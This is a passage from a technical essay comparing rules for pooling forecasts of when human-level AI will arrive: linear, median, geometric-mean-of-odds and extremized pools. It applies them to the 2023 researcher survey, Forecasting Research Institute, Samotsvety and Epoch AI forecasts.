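Choosing a power from past results risks fitting it to the quirks of those questions, so a value from theory is attractive. The best known comes from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*. They consider forecasts of a number, such as next year's economic growth, and move the average away from the prior, which is the estimate that everyone would give before seeing any evidence:

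pooled estimate = prior + d · (average estimate − prior)

One of their examples is a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Two experts each see a separate flip land heads, and each raises their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who saw both flips would say 3/4. That is 1.5 times as far from the prior of 1/2 as the experts' 2/3, so the correct d is 1.5.

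In general the pooler doesn't know how the experts' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden imagine an adversary who chooses the overlap to make the pooling method do as badly as possible, and they derive a factor with a guaranteed minimum performance:

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The extremizing factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. With five experts, extremizing guarantees 41% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the evidence would achieve, compared with 34% for averaging. No method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%.

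The guarantee requires a condition called projective substitutes, which roughly means that each new piece of evidence is less useful to someone who already has the others. This condition can fail if, for example, one forecaster knows how much computing power a milestone needs and another knows how much will be available. Neither fact alone narrows down the date much, but together they might almost settle it, and no formula could recover that date from the two vague forecasts.

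Some forecasters apply the factor to log-odds, which the theorem doesn't cover. Doing so would make the panel's S(2050) 7.9% with the factor for five experts, or 5.8% with a factor of 1.73. But the original formula can give impossible results for small probabilities. With a prior of 50% and a d of 1.53, it turns the linear pool's S(2100) of 10.6% into about −10%.

### The fixed point at 50%

Extremizing log-odds can thin or thicken the late tail. It lowers pooled probabilities below 50% and raises those above. A probability of 50% doesn't move, because its log-odds are zero and stay zero at any power. A pooled S(2050) of 60%, close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert answers imply, would rise to 65% at a power of 1.5.

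Extremizing therefore leaves the pooled median date unchanged, at mid-2038 for this panel, and thins both tails. At a power of 1.5, the panel's chance of arrival by the end of 2031 roughly halves, as does its chance of arrival after 2050, and the 90% date moves from 2057 to 2049. Whether extremizing raises or lowers the chance of arrival by 2050 depends only on whether the pooled median is before or after 2050.

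Extremizing makes the pooled survival curve fall faster at distant dates. For the two forecasters whose survival curves fall like t⁻¹ and t⁻³, the geometric mean of odds falls like t⁻². A power of 1.5 makes this t⁻³, which matches the thinner-tailed forecaster, and any higher power makes the pool's tail thinner than both. Extremizing also lowers the probability of "never". If all five panel members gave it 10%, a power of 1.5 would reduce it to 3.6% despite their agreement.

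### Extremizing a whole density

Someone who prefers the logarithmic pool might extremize the whole distribution at once, by raising the pooled density to the power a and rescaling it. The result then depends on how one measures time. At a power of 1.5, the panel gives:

| | Median date | S(2050) | S(2100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | mid-2037 | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| Extremized in log-years | mid-2037 | 11.4% | 0.2% |
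| Extremized in years | early 2035 | 6.0% | 0.07% |

Converting a density from log-years to years divides it by t, the wait in years, because a step of one year is a smaller step in log-years when the wait is long. The weights in an ordinary logarithmic pool add up to one, so the pool contains this factor exactly once and gives the same forecast on either scale. Raising the density to the power 1.5 turns 1/t into 1/t^1.5. The extra 1/√t gives more weight to early dates, so the median moves as well as the tail.

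Extremizing the odds date by date avoids the problem, because the probability of arrival after a given date, such as 2050, is the same in any unit. Another solution is to extremize relative to a starting density f₀, by rescaling f₀ · (f/f₀)^a to integrate to 1. Changing the unit then affects f and f₀ equally, so their ratio stays the same. Extremizing without a starting density amounts to assuming that every year was equally likely beforehand if time is measured in years, or that every doubling of the wait was equally likely if it is measured in log-years.

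The extremized pool's weights add up to *a* instead of one, so it is no longer externally Bayesian. Ruling out a period entirely still gives the same result whether it is done before or after pooling, since zero to any positive power is zero.

### Forecasters who read the same papers

The main objection to extremizing timelines is that the forecasters' evidence overlaps heavily. They see the same benchmark results, read the same reports and often know one another's forecasts. Satopää and colleagues would extremize less when forecasters collaborate, share resources or face a hard problem, and all three conditions apply to AI timelines.

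Some published timelines contain hardly any independent evidence. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives examples of how people might disclose this, such as saying that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into someone else's model, or simply adopted its author's view. If five people take a 20% chance of late arrival from one report, raising the pooled odds to the power of 2.5 lowers that chance to 3%, even though four of them added no evidence.

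Forecasters can reduce the overlap by reporting what they would think without deferring to others. A commenter on Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* usually does this to avoid cascades of deference, and says that deferring would make their distribution somewhat wider and its median later. But the commenter finds it hard to separate the view they would hold without deferring from the one they would hold if they deferred, because they formed their views by talking to many different people.

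Shared evidence can even make the correct forecast less extreme than the average. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two experts each know the outcomes of two loans and predict whether the next borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely. One saw two defaults and forecasts 75%, while the other saw one default and forecasts 50%, so the average is 62.5%. If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the correct forecast is 67%. If they had one loan in common, it must have been a default, so two of three loans defaulted and the correct forecast is 60%.

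One reply is to estimate how much the forecasters' information overlaps instead of assuming that it doesn't. Satopää and colleagues estimate this from the forecasts, since in their model people who share much of their information give similar answers, and well-informed people give answers far from 50%. Because the forecasters on the worked panel disagree so widely, this method would probably estimate little overlap and extremize strongly. That would be right if A and E had seen or used different evidence, but wrong if they had read the same papers and one of them had misjudged what the papers imply.

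Overconfidence further weakens the case for extremizing. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that if two forecasters have independent evidence but both report log-odds twice as large as it justifies, the plain average of their log-odds is exactly right, because their exaggeration has already extremized it. The panel's individual ranges look too narrow for how much its members disagree, so their forecasts may already be partly extremized. How much extremizing has helped on questions with known answers is a separate matter, and most of those questions took far less time to resolve than a forecast for 2050 will.

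### A base rate instead of 50%

The other reply is to keep extremizing, but away from a more sensible baseline than 50%. In the theory, the pool should move away from what everybody believed before seeing their own evidence. Satopää and Ungar (2015) define extremizing this way for forecasts of quantities, and Lichtendahl and colleagues do so for probabilities. In their example, it rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

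Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence both give a 30% chance of rain there. Extremizing from 50% with a power of 2 lowers this to 16%. But both of them had evidence that raised the chance from 10%, and combining it gives 62%. The formula is

extremized log-odds = base log-odds + a · (average log-odds − base log-odds)

The ordinary method of extremizing is the special case in which the base rate is 50%. For timelines, that means a 50% chance of arrival by every date. The only timeline distribution that fits gives a 50% chance of immediate arrival and a 50% chance that AI never arrives, which nobody believes.

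Extremizing relative to a base rate raises S(2050) if the pool is above that rate and lowers it if the pool is below. The case for extremizing is weaker when the forecasts fall on both sides of the base rate. In the published version of *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl and colleagues report that their method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened far more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. The panel's forecasts for 2050 range from 1.3% to 81.4%, so most plausible base rates lie between them.

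Human-level AI has never arrived before, so we can't get a base rate by counting past cases, as we can with thousands of past days in Phoenix. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to construct one from common-sense assumptions and the history of other ambitious technologies. The central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other reasonable settings gave 1% to 18%. A companion post, *Report on semi-informative priors*, gives a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. A straight line between the central figures gives about 11% by 2050, so S(2050) is about 89%.

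Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the method treats AI development as a series of trials, each of which might succeed. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. If each year since 1956 counts as a failed trial, the rule gives an S(2050) of 75%. Davidson found severe problems with using it for AGI. A commenter on another copy of the Epoch post finds part of the model reasonable at this level of abstraction, but calls another part useless, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial with a sensible probability of success.

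A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposes a very different starting point, the growth in the number of people qualified to think about the question. If that number grows exponentially, most of these people will live near the end of the period before AGI, so a randomly chosen one should expect AGI within about one doubling. S(2050) would then be 19% if the number doubles every ten years and 4% if it doubles every five.

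| Starting point | Base rate for S(2050) | Panel's S(2050) at power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's central estimates | 89% | 3.1% |
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials | 75% | 4.9% |
| Even odds | 50% | 8.3% |
| Observers double every ten years | 19% | 15.7% |
| Observers double every five years | 4% | 32% |

A base rate that puts AI's arrival later produces a thinner late tail. The formula treats the gap between the base rate and the panel's average forecast as evidence, and assumes that the group has more of that evidence than its average member. With a later base rate, the panel seems to have more evidence for early arrival.

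A base rate also has to be specified for every date. At a power of 1.5, if the base rate's log-odds of survival ever fall more than three times as fast as the panel's average log-odds, the extremized survival probability rises over time, which is impossible.

It is also unclear how much public evidence the base rate should include. Davidson's estimates suit someone who knows little about recent AI systems and learns about them only through the forecasts. Anyone pooling timelines today has probably read much of what the forecasters have read, so their base rate should include that evidence, which could put it close to the pooled forecast. If the base rate were 16.7%, the panel's S(2050) would stay at 16.7% whatever the power.

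## What the choice of rule does to real AI timeline data

In the worked example, one forecaster is far from the other four, which largely determines how the pooling rules rank. Real sets of forecasts are spread differently. In the largest set, the median pool gives a higher probability of arrival after 2050 than the linear pool does. In a group of eight forecasters who broadly agree, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds give nearly the same late tail, and fitting smooth curves to the forecasters' answers changes that tail more than switching between the two rules does.

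### A survey of 2,778 researchers

The largest collection of timeline forecasts is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its dates no longer reflect current opinion. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that it was still the latest large expert survey in early 2026, although central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power had by then moved to the 2030s. Todd also found that AI experts' recent short-range forecasts expected slower progress than occurred. The survey is still a good test of pooling rules because it has so many answers to the same questions.

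The survey had two questions about human-level AI. One asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (1,714 answers). The other asked when machines could do the same for every occupation (774 answers). Both asked about feasibility, not adoption. The pooled 50% dates are about 70 years apart, although the questions look almost equivalent. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. They point out that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that people answered the occupations question just after considering specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

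Half of the respondents gave probabilities for three fixed dates, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and averaged the cumulative curves, which is linear pooling.

Adamczewski reanalysed the answers with several changes at once. He merged the two questions, giving them equal weight, replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, and took the median instead of the mean. His table compares the results:

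| | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median pool | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues give 2116 for the 50% date on occupations, a small discrepancy that makes little difference here.)

### Separating the rule from the merging

The bottom row differs from the others in both the question and the rule, but the dates in the table are enough to separate their effects. A linear pool of two equally weighted groups is the average of the groups' own linear pools. By 2110, the tasks curve has reached 80% and the occupations curve 50%, so the linear pool of the merged answers is at 65%, which leaves a 35% chance of later arrival. The median pool of the same answers passes 80% seven years earlier, so it leaves less than a 20% chance of arrival after 2110.

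Other dates require some interpolation. Drawing straight lines between the known points, including the 10% date of 2037 for occupations, gives estimates that should be right to within a few percentage points:

| | S(2050) | S(2100) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, linear pool | 49% | 25% |
| Occupations, linear pool | 81% | 55% |
| Both questions, linear pool | 65% | 40% |
| Both questions, median pool | 78% | 23% |

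The last two rows differ in both rule and curve, but Adamczewski found that the change of curve had a minimal effect, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of the rule. Switching from the linear pool to the median raises the probability of arrival after 2050 by 13 points and lowers the probability of arrival after 2100 by 17 points. The choice of question has a larger effect, since asking about occupations instead of tasks raises both probabilities by 30 points or more.

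The pooling rule hardly affects the 50% date. The linear pool of the merged answers reaches 50% in the 2070s or around 2080, close to the median pool's 2073. Adamczewski notes that his method gives nearly the same 50% year as the original method when he keeps the questions separate. So the move from 2047, the survey's most quoted date, to 2073 comes almost entirely from merging the questions.

The outer dates, however, depend on the pooling rule. With the merged answers, the linear pool reaches 20% in about 2037 and the median pool in 2048. The median pool reaches 80% in 2103. The linear pool reaches it only after 2110, perhaps long after, because the occupations curve takes more than seven centuries to climb from 50% to 80%.

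Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because the median probability and the median date give the same curve, and he calls the mean a reasonable option. He is much more confident that the published curve should come with the range of individual opinion. The middle half of the merged forecasts ran from 1% to 60% for arrival by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for arrival by 2103.

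### Later at first, earlier afterwards

The same crossing appears on all six questions that Adamczewski plotted separately, four of which were about single occupations. The median pool at first gives a lower probability of arrival than the linear pool, and eventually gives a higher one.

The early part of this pattern is visible without any fitted curves, in the answers of the people who gave probabilities for fixed dates. Subtracting their mean and median answers from 100% gives the chance of a longer wait:

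| | Linear pool | Median pool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, more than 10 years | 82% | 90% |
| Tasks, more than 20 years | 65% | 70% |
| Tasks, more than 40 years | 45% | 50% |
| Occupations, more than 10 years | 94% | 100% |
| Occupations, more than 20 years | 88% | 98% |
| Occupations, more than 50 years | 75% | 90% |

For an early date, most people give arrival a low probability and a few give it a high one. Since no forecast can go below zero, the few high ones pull the mean above the median. For a late date, most people give a probability close to 100%, and the doubters pull the mean below the median.

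The occupations question is the most extreme case. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves give very low probabilities of arrival, while a minority give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, there is a big cluster near zero and another near 100%. By 2200, the median has overtaken the mean. For 2500, most of the curves are close to 100%, but a sizeable minority are still low enough to pull down the mean, so the linear pool doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

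Around the end of this century, the median falls in or near the gap between the clusters, so it is as unstable as it was for the divided panel discussed earlier.

The crossing also explains why taking the median moves S(2050) in opposite directions in the survey and the worked panel. Four of the panel's five invented forecasters think arrival by 2050 is more likely than not, so taking the median lowers S(2050) from 27.7% to 13.7%. In the merged survey answers, most forecasts put the probability of arrival by 2050 below 50%, so taking the median raises S(2050), even though it lowers S(2100).

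Some of the spread that the linear pool preserves comes from the form of the question rather than from disagreement. On the tasks question, Grace and colleagues found that the pooled 50% date was 17 years away for people who gave dates and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. Respondents were assigned a form at random, so the gap must come mostly from the form. A linear pool of everyone's curves still becomes wider, just as it would if the gap were a difference of opinion. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable here instead of divided, but argues for combining the answers anyway because people need a usable result.

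### Why the log-odds average failed

Adamczewski couldn't apply the geometric mean of odds directly to the survey. For nearly every year, many of the fitted curves gave probabilities so close to 0% or 100% that his software treated them as exactly 0% or 100%, and under this method such values override any less extreme ones.

Computer arithmetic causes part of the problem. A computer can store a probability of one in a billion billion, but it rounds one minus that number to exactly 1. Extremely confident forecasts of arrival therefore become certainties while equally confident forecasts of non-arrival don't, which unfairly favors the early forecasters. A better number format would fix this, but it wouldn't help with the many people who typed 0% or 100% themselves. On the occupations question, at least 15% of those who gave probabilities put the chance of arrival within 50 years at zero.

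He then tried winsorizing with various caps and found by eye that the linear pool resembles the geometric mean of odds with a cap of about 10%. He considers this cap extreme, particularly because the survey asked half its respondents for their 10% and 90% dates. It would be odd to ask for those answers and then distrust anything beyond them.

A polarised survey would produce roughly this match whatever the respondents knew about AI. Suppose that everyone is certain, and that a share w of them are certain of arrival after some date. The linear pool's survival probability is then w. With a cap of c, the geometric mean of odds gives

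log-odds of survival = (2w − 1) · ln((1 − c) / c)

The results are:

| Share certain of late arrival | Linear pool | 10% cap | 1% cap | 0.1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 21% | 6% | 2% |
| 30% | 30% | 29% | 14% | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 39% | 29% | 20% |

A 10% cap reproduces the linear pool almost exactly. When the camps are nearly equal, the best match is a cap of 12% (odds of about 1 to 7.4). Adamczewski's cap is close to the value this arithmetic gives for the occupations question, where the answers form two clusters. The explanation is weaker for the tasks question, where the answers are less polarised. In either case, the resemblance is not independent support for the linear pool.

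The match can't hold at very distant dates, because a 10% cap keeps the pooled survival probability at or above 10%. As on the worked panel, the late tail under this rule depends mostly on the cap. With 30% of people certain of late arrival, the pooled probability can be anywhere from 6% to 29%, depending on the cap.

### A median date with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question from spring 2026 is far more current. The Institute's heading for the result gives a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but that date holds only if AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Extending the first section's correction for 2050 to the other dates gives:

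| By | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Multiplied by 80% | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the 50% date moves to the late 2050s. The superforecasters had the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047, which implies a 60% chance of AGI after 2047 or never.

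These products are useful corrections to the headline, but they are nobody's forecast, because the two medians can come from different experts. Imagine three experts who give AGI before 2100 probabilities of 95%, 80% and 40%. On the condition that it happens, they give arrival by 2050 probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, in some order. The product of the medians is always 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their actual forecasts depend on who gave which answer:

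| Probability before 2100 | By 2050 if so | By 2050 overall | By 2050 if so, answers rearranged | By 2050 overall, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 76% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 80% | 64% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Mean | 50% | 37% | 50% | 40% |

The true median forecast is 20% under one arrangement and 47.5% under the other, though both would produce the same published medians. The means vary much less.

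Even so, the medians limit the possible results for the real panel. At least half of the experts have a conditional median of 2050 or later, so each of these experts gives AGI by 2050 a conditional probability of 50% or less. Multiplying that by the expert's own probability of AGI before 2100 cannot raise it. The median pool's S(2050) is therefore at least 50%, regardless of which conditional median goes with which probability of AGI before 2100. Its S(2100) is 20%, taken directly from the experts' answers about AGI before 2100.

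The linear pool is harder to estimate. If the median expert gives 80% to AGI before 2100, the mean could be as low as 40%, with half the panel at zero and the rest at 80%, or as high as 90%, with half at 80% and the rest at 100%. The linear pool's S(2100) could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Individual forecasts can be further below 80% than above it, so S(2100) seems more likely to be above 20% than below.

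Pooling the panel properly would mean multiplying each expert's conditional curve by that expert's own probability before averaging. Murphy and colleagues' usual method of fitting a curve to each person's quartiles and mixing the curves would supply the conditional part. For the linear pool, the result would be

average of (p · G) = (average p) · (average G) + covariance of p and G

Here p is an expert's probability of AGI before 2100, and G is their conditional probability of arrival by the date in question. The covariance is positive if experts who are more confident in AGI also tend to expect it sooner, which seems plausible. Multiplying the two averages would then make the late tail slightly too fat. In the invented example, the product of the averages is 36%, and the correct means are 37% and 40%.

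### Eight forecasters who mostly agree

The Samotsvety forecasting group met on 21 January 2023 and published its members' individual answers three days later in *update to samotsvety agi timelines*. Eight people forecast when an AI would pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try hard to expose it and compare it with a highly knowledgeable human who can consult experts. Like the 2023 survey, these forecasts are now old, but anyone can pool them again. The members gave probabilities for 2050 and 2100 directly, so the calculation needs no fitted curves:

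| | S(2050) | S(2100) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 37.5% | 19.3% |
| Median pool | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 37.0% | 17.5% |
| The same, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 31.0% | 8.9% |

For the Samotsvety group, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds are less than two percentage points apart even for 2100, compared with 10.6% and 0.9% on the worked panel. The gap is smaller because nobody in the Samotsvety group is close to certain. Their probabilities of arrival after 2100 range from 7% to 33%, while the worked panel's range from 0.01% to 48%. Extremizing still halves the tail, because its effect doesn't depend on how much the forecasters disagree.

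The research group Epoch AI pooled the same eight forecasts differently for a review of AI timelines. It fitted a gamma distribution to each member's answers and then took the geometric mean of the odds, which gave an S(2050) of 40% and an S(2100) of 11%. Most of the gap between this 11% and the linear pool's 19.3% comes from the fitted curves. Applying the geometric mean of odds to the direct answers lowers S(2100) only to 17.5%, and the curves account for the remaining six or seven points.

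A gamma distribution can't match some of these forecasts. One member gave 75% by 2050 and only 78% by 2100. The simplest gamma curve, an exponential, gives about 98% by 2100 if it starts in 2023 and matches the 2050 answer. A curve with a second parameter can compromise between the two points, but it still has to reach 100% eventually. This member and another put the chance of AGI ever arriving at between 80% and 90%, because a catastrophe might prevent it. Even if nobody else gave "never" any probability, these two forecasts would keep the linear pool's survival probability at 2.5% or more forever, whereas the fitted curves eventually bring it to zero.

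The possibility of "never" has a larger effect on the group's 90% date. The original post gives 2164, the average of six members' dates. It leaves out the other two members, who had no 90% date because they expected a 10% to 20% chance of "never". Ranking those two after everyone else and taking the median gives a date between 2200 and 2250. Epoch AI's fitted curves give 2104. The earliest and latest of these dates are at least 96 years apart, although all three come from forecasts the same eight people made in the same week.

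Adamczewski's finding that the choice of curve has little effect is consistent with this, because he tested it on the mean and the median, which change little when a curve fits badly near 0% or 100%. In one of his examples, a survey respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the gamma curve fitted to the answers gave 99.98%. He calculates that the odds were wrong by a factor of 777. On a panel of five, an error like that would change the linear pool by only two percentage points but the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 3.8. His finding therefore doesn't extend to the geometric mean of odds, which he couldn't run on the survey.

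### Pooling forecasts that are already pools

Epoch AI's review also combined whole sources, in two groups. One group contained five quantitative models, including Davidson's semi-informative priors and a model by Ajeya Cotra that uses biological brains to estimate the computing power needed. The other contained five judgments, including the Samotsvety forecast, the Metaculus forecast and the 2022 edition of the survey of AI researchers. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each source, and their average ratings became the weights. Epoch AI used a linear pool for the models and the geometric mean of odds for the judgments. The 90% dates were 3022 for the models and 2107 for the judgments.

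Nine centuries is a spectacular difference, and one might suspect the pooling rule of causing it. Applying both rules to both groups, with Epoch AI's weights and each source's probabilities for 2050 and 2100, shows otherwise for this century:

| | S(2050), linear pool | S(2050), geometric mean of odds | S(2100), linear pool | S(2100), geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 71% | 76% | 49% | 49% |
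| Five judgments | 43% | 43% | 15% | 12% |

(Epoch AI's own S(2100) for the models is 46%, because it pooled fitted curves.)

Whichever of the two rules is used, the models put arrival much later than the judgments do. Averaging the log-odds even raises the models' pooled probability of arrival after 2050. The probability of arrival by 2050 is only 8% to 11% in three of the five models, and 47% in Cotra's. The late forecasts are therefore the closest to certainty, and averaging the log-odds gives them extra influence, just as it does to A on the worked panel.

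Epoch AI warns that its combined timelines depend even more on the pooling method than on the weights, especially for the models. In the table, this sensitivity appears to lie mostly beyond 2100. One model doesn't reach 50% until after 3000, and another doesn't reach 90% until after 3100. A linear pool keeps these late tails whatever the other models predict.

The geometric mean of odds also has little effect on these judgments because three of the five are already pools. The 2022 survey is a linear pool of several hundred researchers, the Metaculus forecast combines 314 people, and the Samotsvety forecast combines eight. Any survey answers of 0% or 100% were averaged with the others before Epoch AI converted the average to odds. A forecast described as a geometric mean of odds can therefore get much of its late tail from linear pools among its inputs.

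## What disagreement means, and which rule follows from it

Epoch AI pooled quantitative models with one rule and human judgments with another. That makes sense if models and people disagree for different reasons, and most arguments over pooling rules turn on what the reasons are. On the worked panel, forecaster E gives an 81% chance of arrival after 2050, while the other four give between 1% and 36%. E may be the only one who has got it right. Or E may have evidence that the others lack, may have misjudged evidence that they all share, or may have filled in the form carelessly. Each explanation points to a different rule:

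| Why E differs | Rule | S(2050) | S(2100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster is right, and nobody knows which | Linear pool | 27.7% | 10.6% |
| Each forecaster has separate evidence | Geometric mean of odds, extremized (power 1.5) | 8.3% | 0.08% |
| They read the same evidence with random error | Geometric mean of odds | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| Some answers are careless or strategic | Median pool | 13.7% | 0.6% |

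In principle, one could treat the forecasts as data and use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of late arrival given these five people's answers. Dietrich and List (2014) call this the supra-Bayesian approach in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. It requires a model that gives the probability of every possible set of forecasts under every possible outcome, and they doubt that a group could find such a model or agree on it. The explanations in the table are rough substitutes for one.

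### One forecaster is right

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simple justification for the linear pool. Suppose that one of the five forecasters has weighed all the available evidence correctly, that the other four forecasts add nothing to it, and that nobody can tell who the good forecaster is, even after seeing the forecasts. Each forecaster has a one in five chance of being right, so the probability of late arrival is the average of their probabilities, 27.7%. The pool puts 10.6% after 2100, and 9.6 points of that are the chance that E is right and the milestone takes that long.

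The same reasoning applies to models with incompatible assumptions. For example, human-level AI might grow out of today's methods in one model and come from copying human brains in software in another. If exactly one assumption is true, the pooled probability is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by the chance that each model's assumption is true. Even some people who average log-odds by default make an exception here.

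Human forecasters' views are seldom so clearly mutually exclusive. E gives a 19% chance of arrival by 2050, so E has presumably already given the others' view some weight. Dietrich and List conclude that fairness can justify linear pooling but that good use of evidence can't, partly because a linear pool with fixed weights isn't externally Bayesian. *Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that the weights should shift towards the experts who best anticipated each new piece of evidence. This answers the objection about updating, but it doesn't address the concern that E has already allowed for the others' view.

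### Each forecaster knows something different

The linear pool gives badly wrong results when forecasters have each drawn the right conclusion from their own evidence. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's coin example, one person saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and another saw 30. Averaging their distributions for the coin's bias produces two peaks, near 30% and 70%. But the 200 tosses together support a single peak at 50%, a value that each person had almost ruled out.

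If the forecasters began with the same prior and each gathered independent evidence, the correct method is to multiply. Dividing a forecaster's odds by the prior odds gives the strength of that forecaster's evidence, so

pooled odds = prior odds × (odds₁ / prior odds) × … × (oddsₙ / prior odds)

This is the same as extremizing away from the prior with a power equal to the number of forecasters. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) multiplies odds in the same way. In its example, a newspaper reader who gives an event 40% learns that a columnist gives it 80% and moves to 73%, whereas splitting the difference would give 60%. *Support for Geometric Pooling* cites a proof that, when everyone starts from the same prior, a linear pool with positive weights cannot match the Bayesian answer except in trivial cases.

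The difficulty is that someone has to supply the prior, and it determines what E's forecast means:

| Prior S(2050) | What E's 81.4% implies | What A's 1.3% implies |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | Evidence for arrival by 2050, by a factor of 1.9 | Evidence for arrival by 2050, by a factor of about 640 |
| 50% | Evidence for later arrival, by a factor of 4.4 | Evidence for arrival by 2050, by a factor of 79 |
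| 20% | Evidence for later arrival, by a factor of 17 | Evidence for arrival by 2050, by a factor of 20 |

The 89% prior comes from Davidson's central estimates. With that prior, E has almost no evidence and is just unsure, while A must have unusually strong evidence. With a prior of 20%, E and A have about equally strong evidence pointing in opposite directions. We can't tell from E's curve which description is true.

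AlexMennen suggests getting a prior from a second group of people who are trained in calibration, know little about the subject, and agree not to research it much. Their pooled odds would be the starting point for interpreting the experts' odds. Such people may be hard to find for AI timelines, because much of the experts' evidence has already reached the public through the news.

Pooling forecasts can give the wrong probability even when it starts from a correct prior. Suppose three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each gives the third player a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have given 0% if they held the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Any average of the two forecasts gives 50%, and multiplying the correct prior odds by the evidence from each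 forecast gives only 67%.

### Does an extreme forecast show knowledge?

*Aggregating forecasts* bases the case for averaging log-odds without extremizing on the rule's consistency when everyone learns the same news and its accuracy in tests. Supporters also argue that the rule takes account of how confident insiders are. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10%, and an insider gives it either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The linear pool is about 5% in both cases, but averaging log-odds gives 1.0% in the first and 0.3% in the second.

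AlexMennen calls this example "cheating" because it stipulates that the more extreme forecaster is the better informed one. If you knew that, you would give the insider more weight under any rule. An extreme probability can also come from ignorance. Someone who knows nothing special about a coin gives any particular sequence of 20 flips a chance of about one in a million. Giving one sequence 10% is less extreme, but it implies a claim to know something very interesting about the coin.

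Similarly, in the worked panel, A looks like the confident forecaster at 2050, with a 1.3% chance of later arrival. But E is the extreme forecaster at the end of 2031, with only a 1.4% chance of arrival by then, despite having the widest distribution on the panel. Including E cuts the pooled chance of arrival by that date from 25% to 15% under the geometric mean of odds, but only from 30% to 24% under the linear pool. E gets this extra influence by expecting a long wait, whether or not E knows anything about the next five years.

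A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* built a simulation in which forecasters with more extreme probabilities tend to know more. Every forecaster follows the same news about an event that starts at 50%, but each stops at a random moment. Those who stop later tend to be further from 50%. Averaging the log-odds beat averaging the probabilities across a wide range of settings, and AlexMennen accepted that the model supports log-odds for good reasons. The result applies to timelines only if 50% is a sensible starting point for the date in question. If the starting point for S(2050) were 89%, E would look like someone who stopped following the news early.

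AlexMennen's other main objection concerns probabilities that ought to add up. Suppose three forecasters divide the future into arrival before 2035, arrival from 2035 to 2050, and arrival after 2050. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The linear pool gives each period a third. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% each to the first and last periods, which leaves 35% for the middle. It thins both tails even though the panel as a whole favours no period.

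### The same evidence, read with error

Suppose instead that all five have read the same papers, and that each one's log-odds equal the correct figure plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. As the panel grows, the errors cancel out in the average, and the median also approaches the correct figure. Dietrich and List likewise prefer geometric pooling when people have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it.

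AlexMennen pointed out that the errors don't cancel fully in a small panel, which affects the answer. The log-odds of A to E have a standard deviation of 2.2, so their average has a standard error of about 1, which gives a range of 7% to 35%. That range extends further above 16.7% than below it. If the errors follow a bell curve and no value was more likely beforehand, the expected probability of late arrival is about 20.5%. The commenter who had proposed the model conceded the point but replied that the effect disappears with enough forecasters, whereas the linear pool's error does not.

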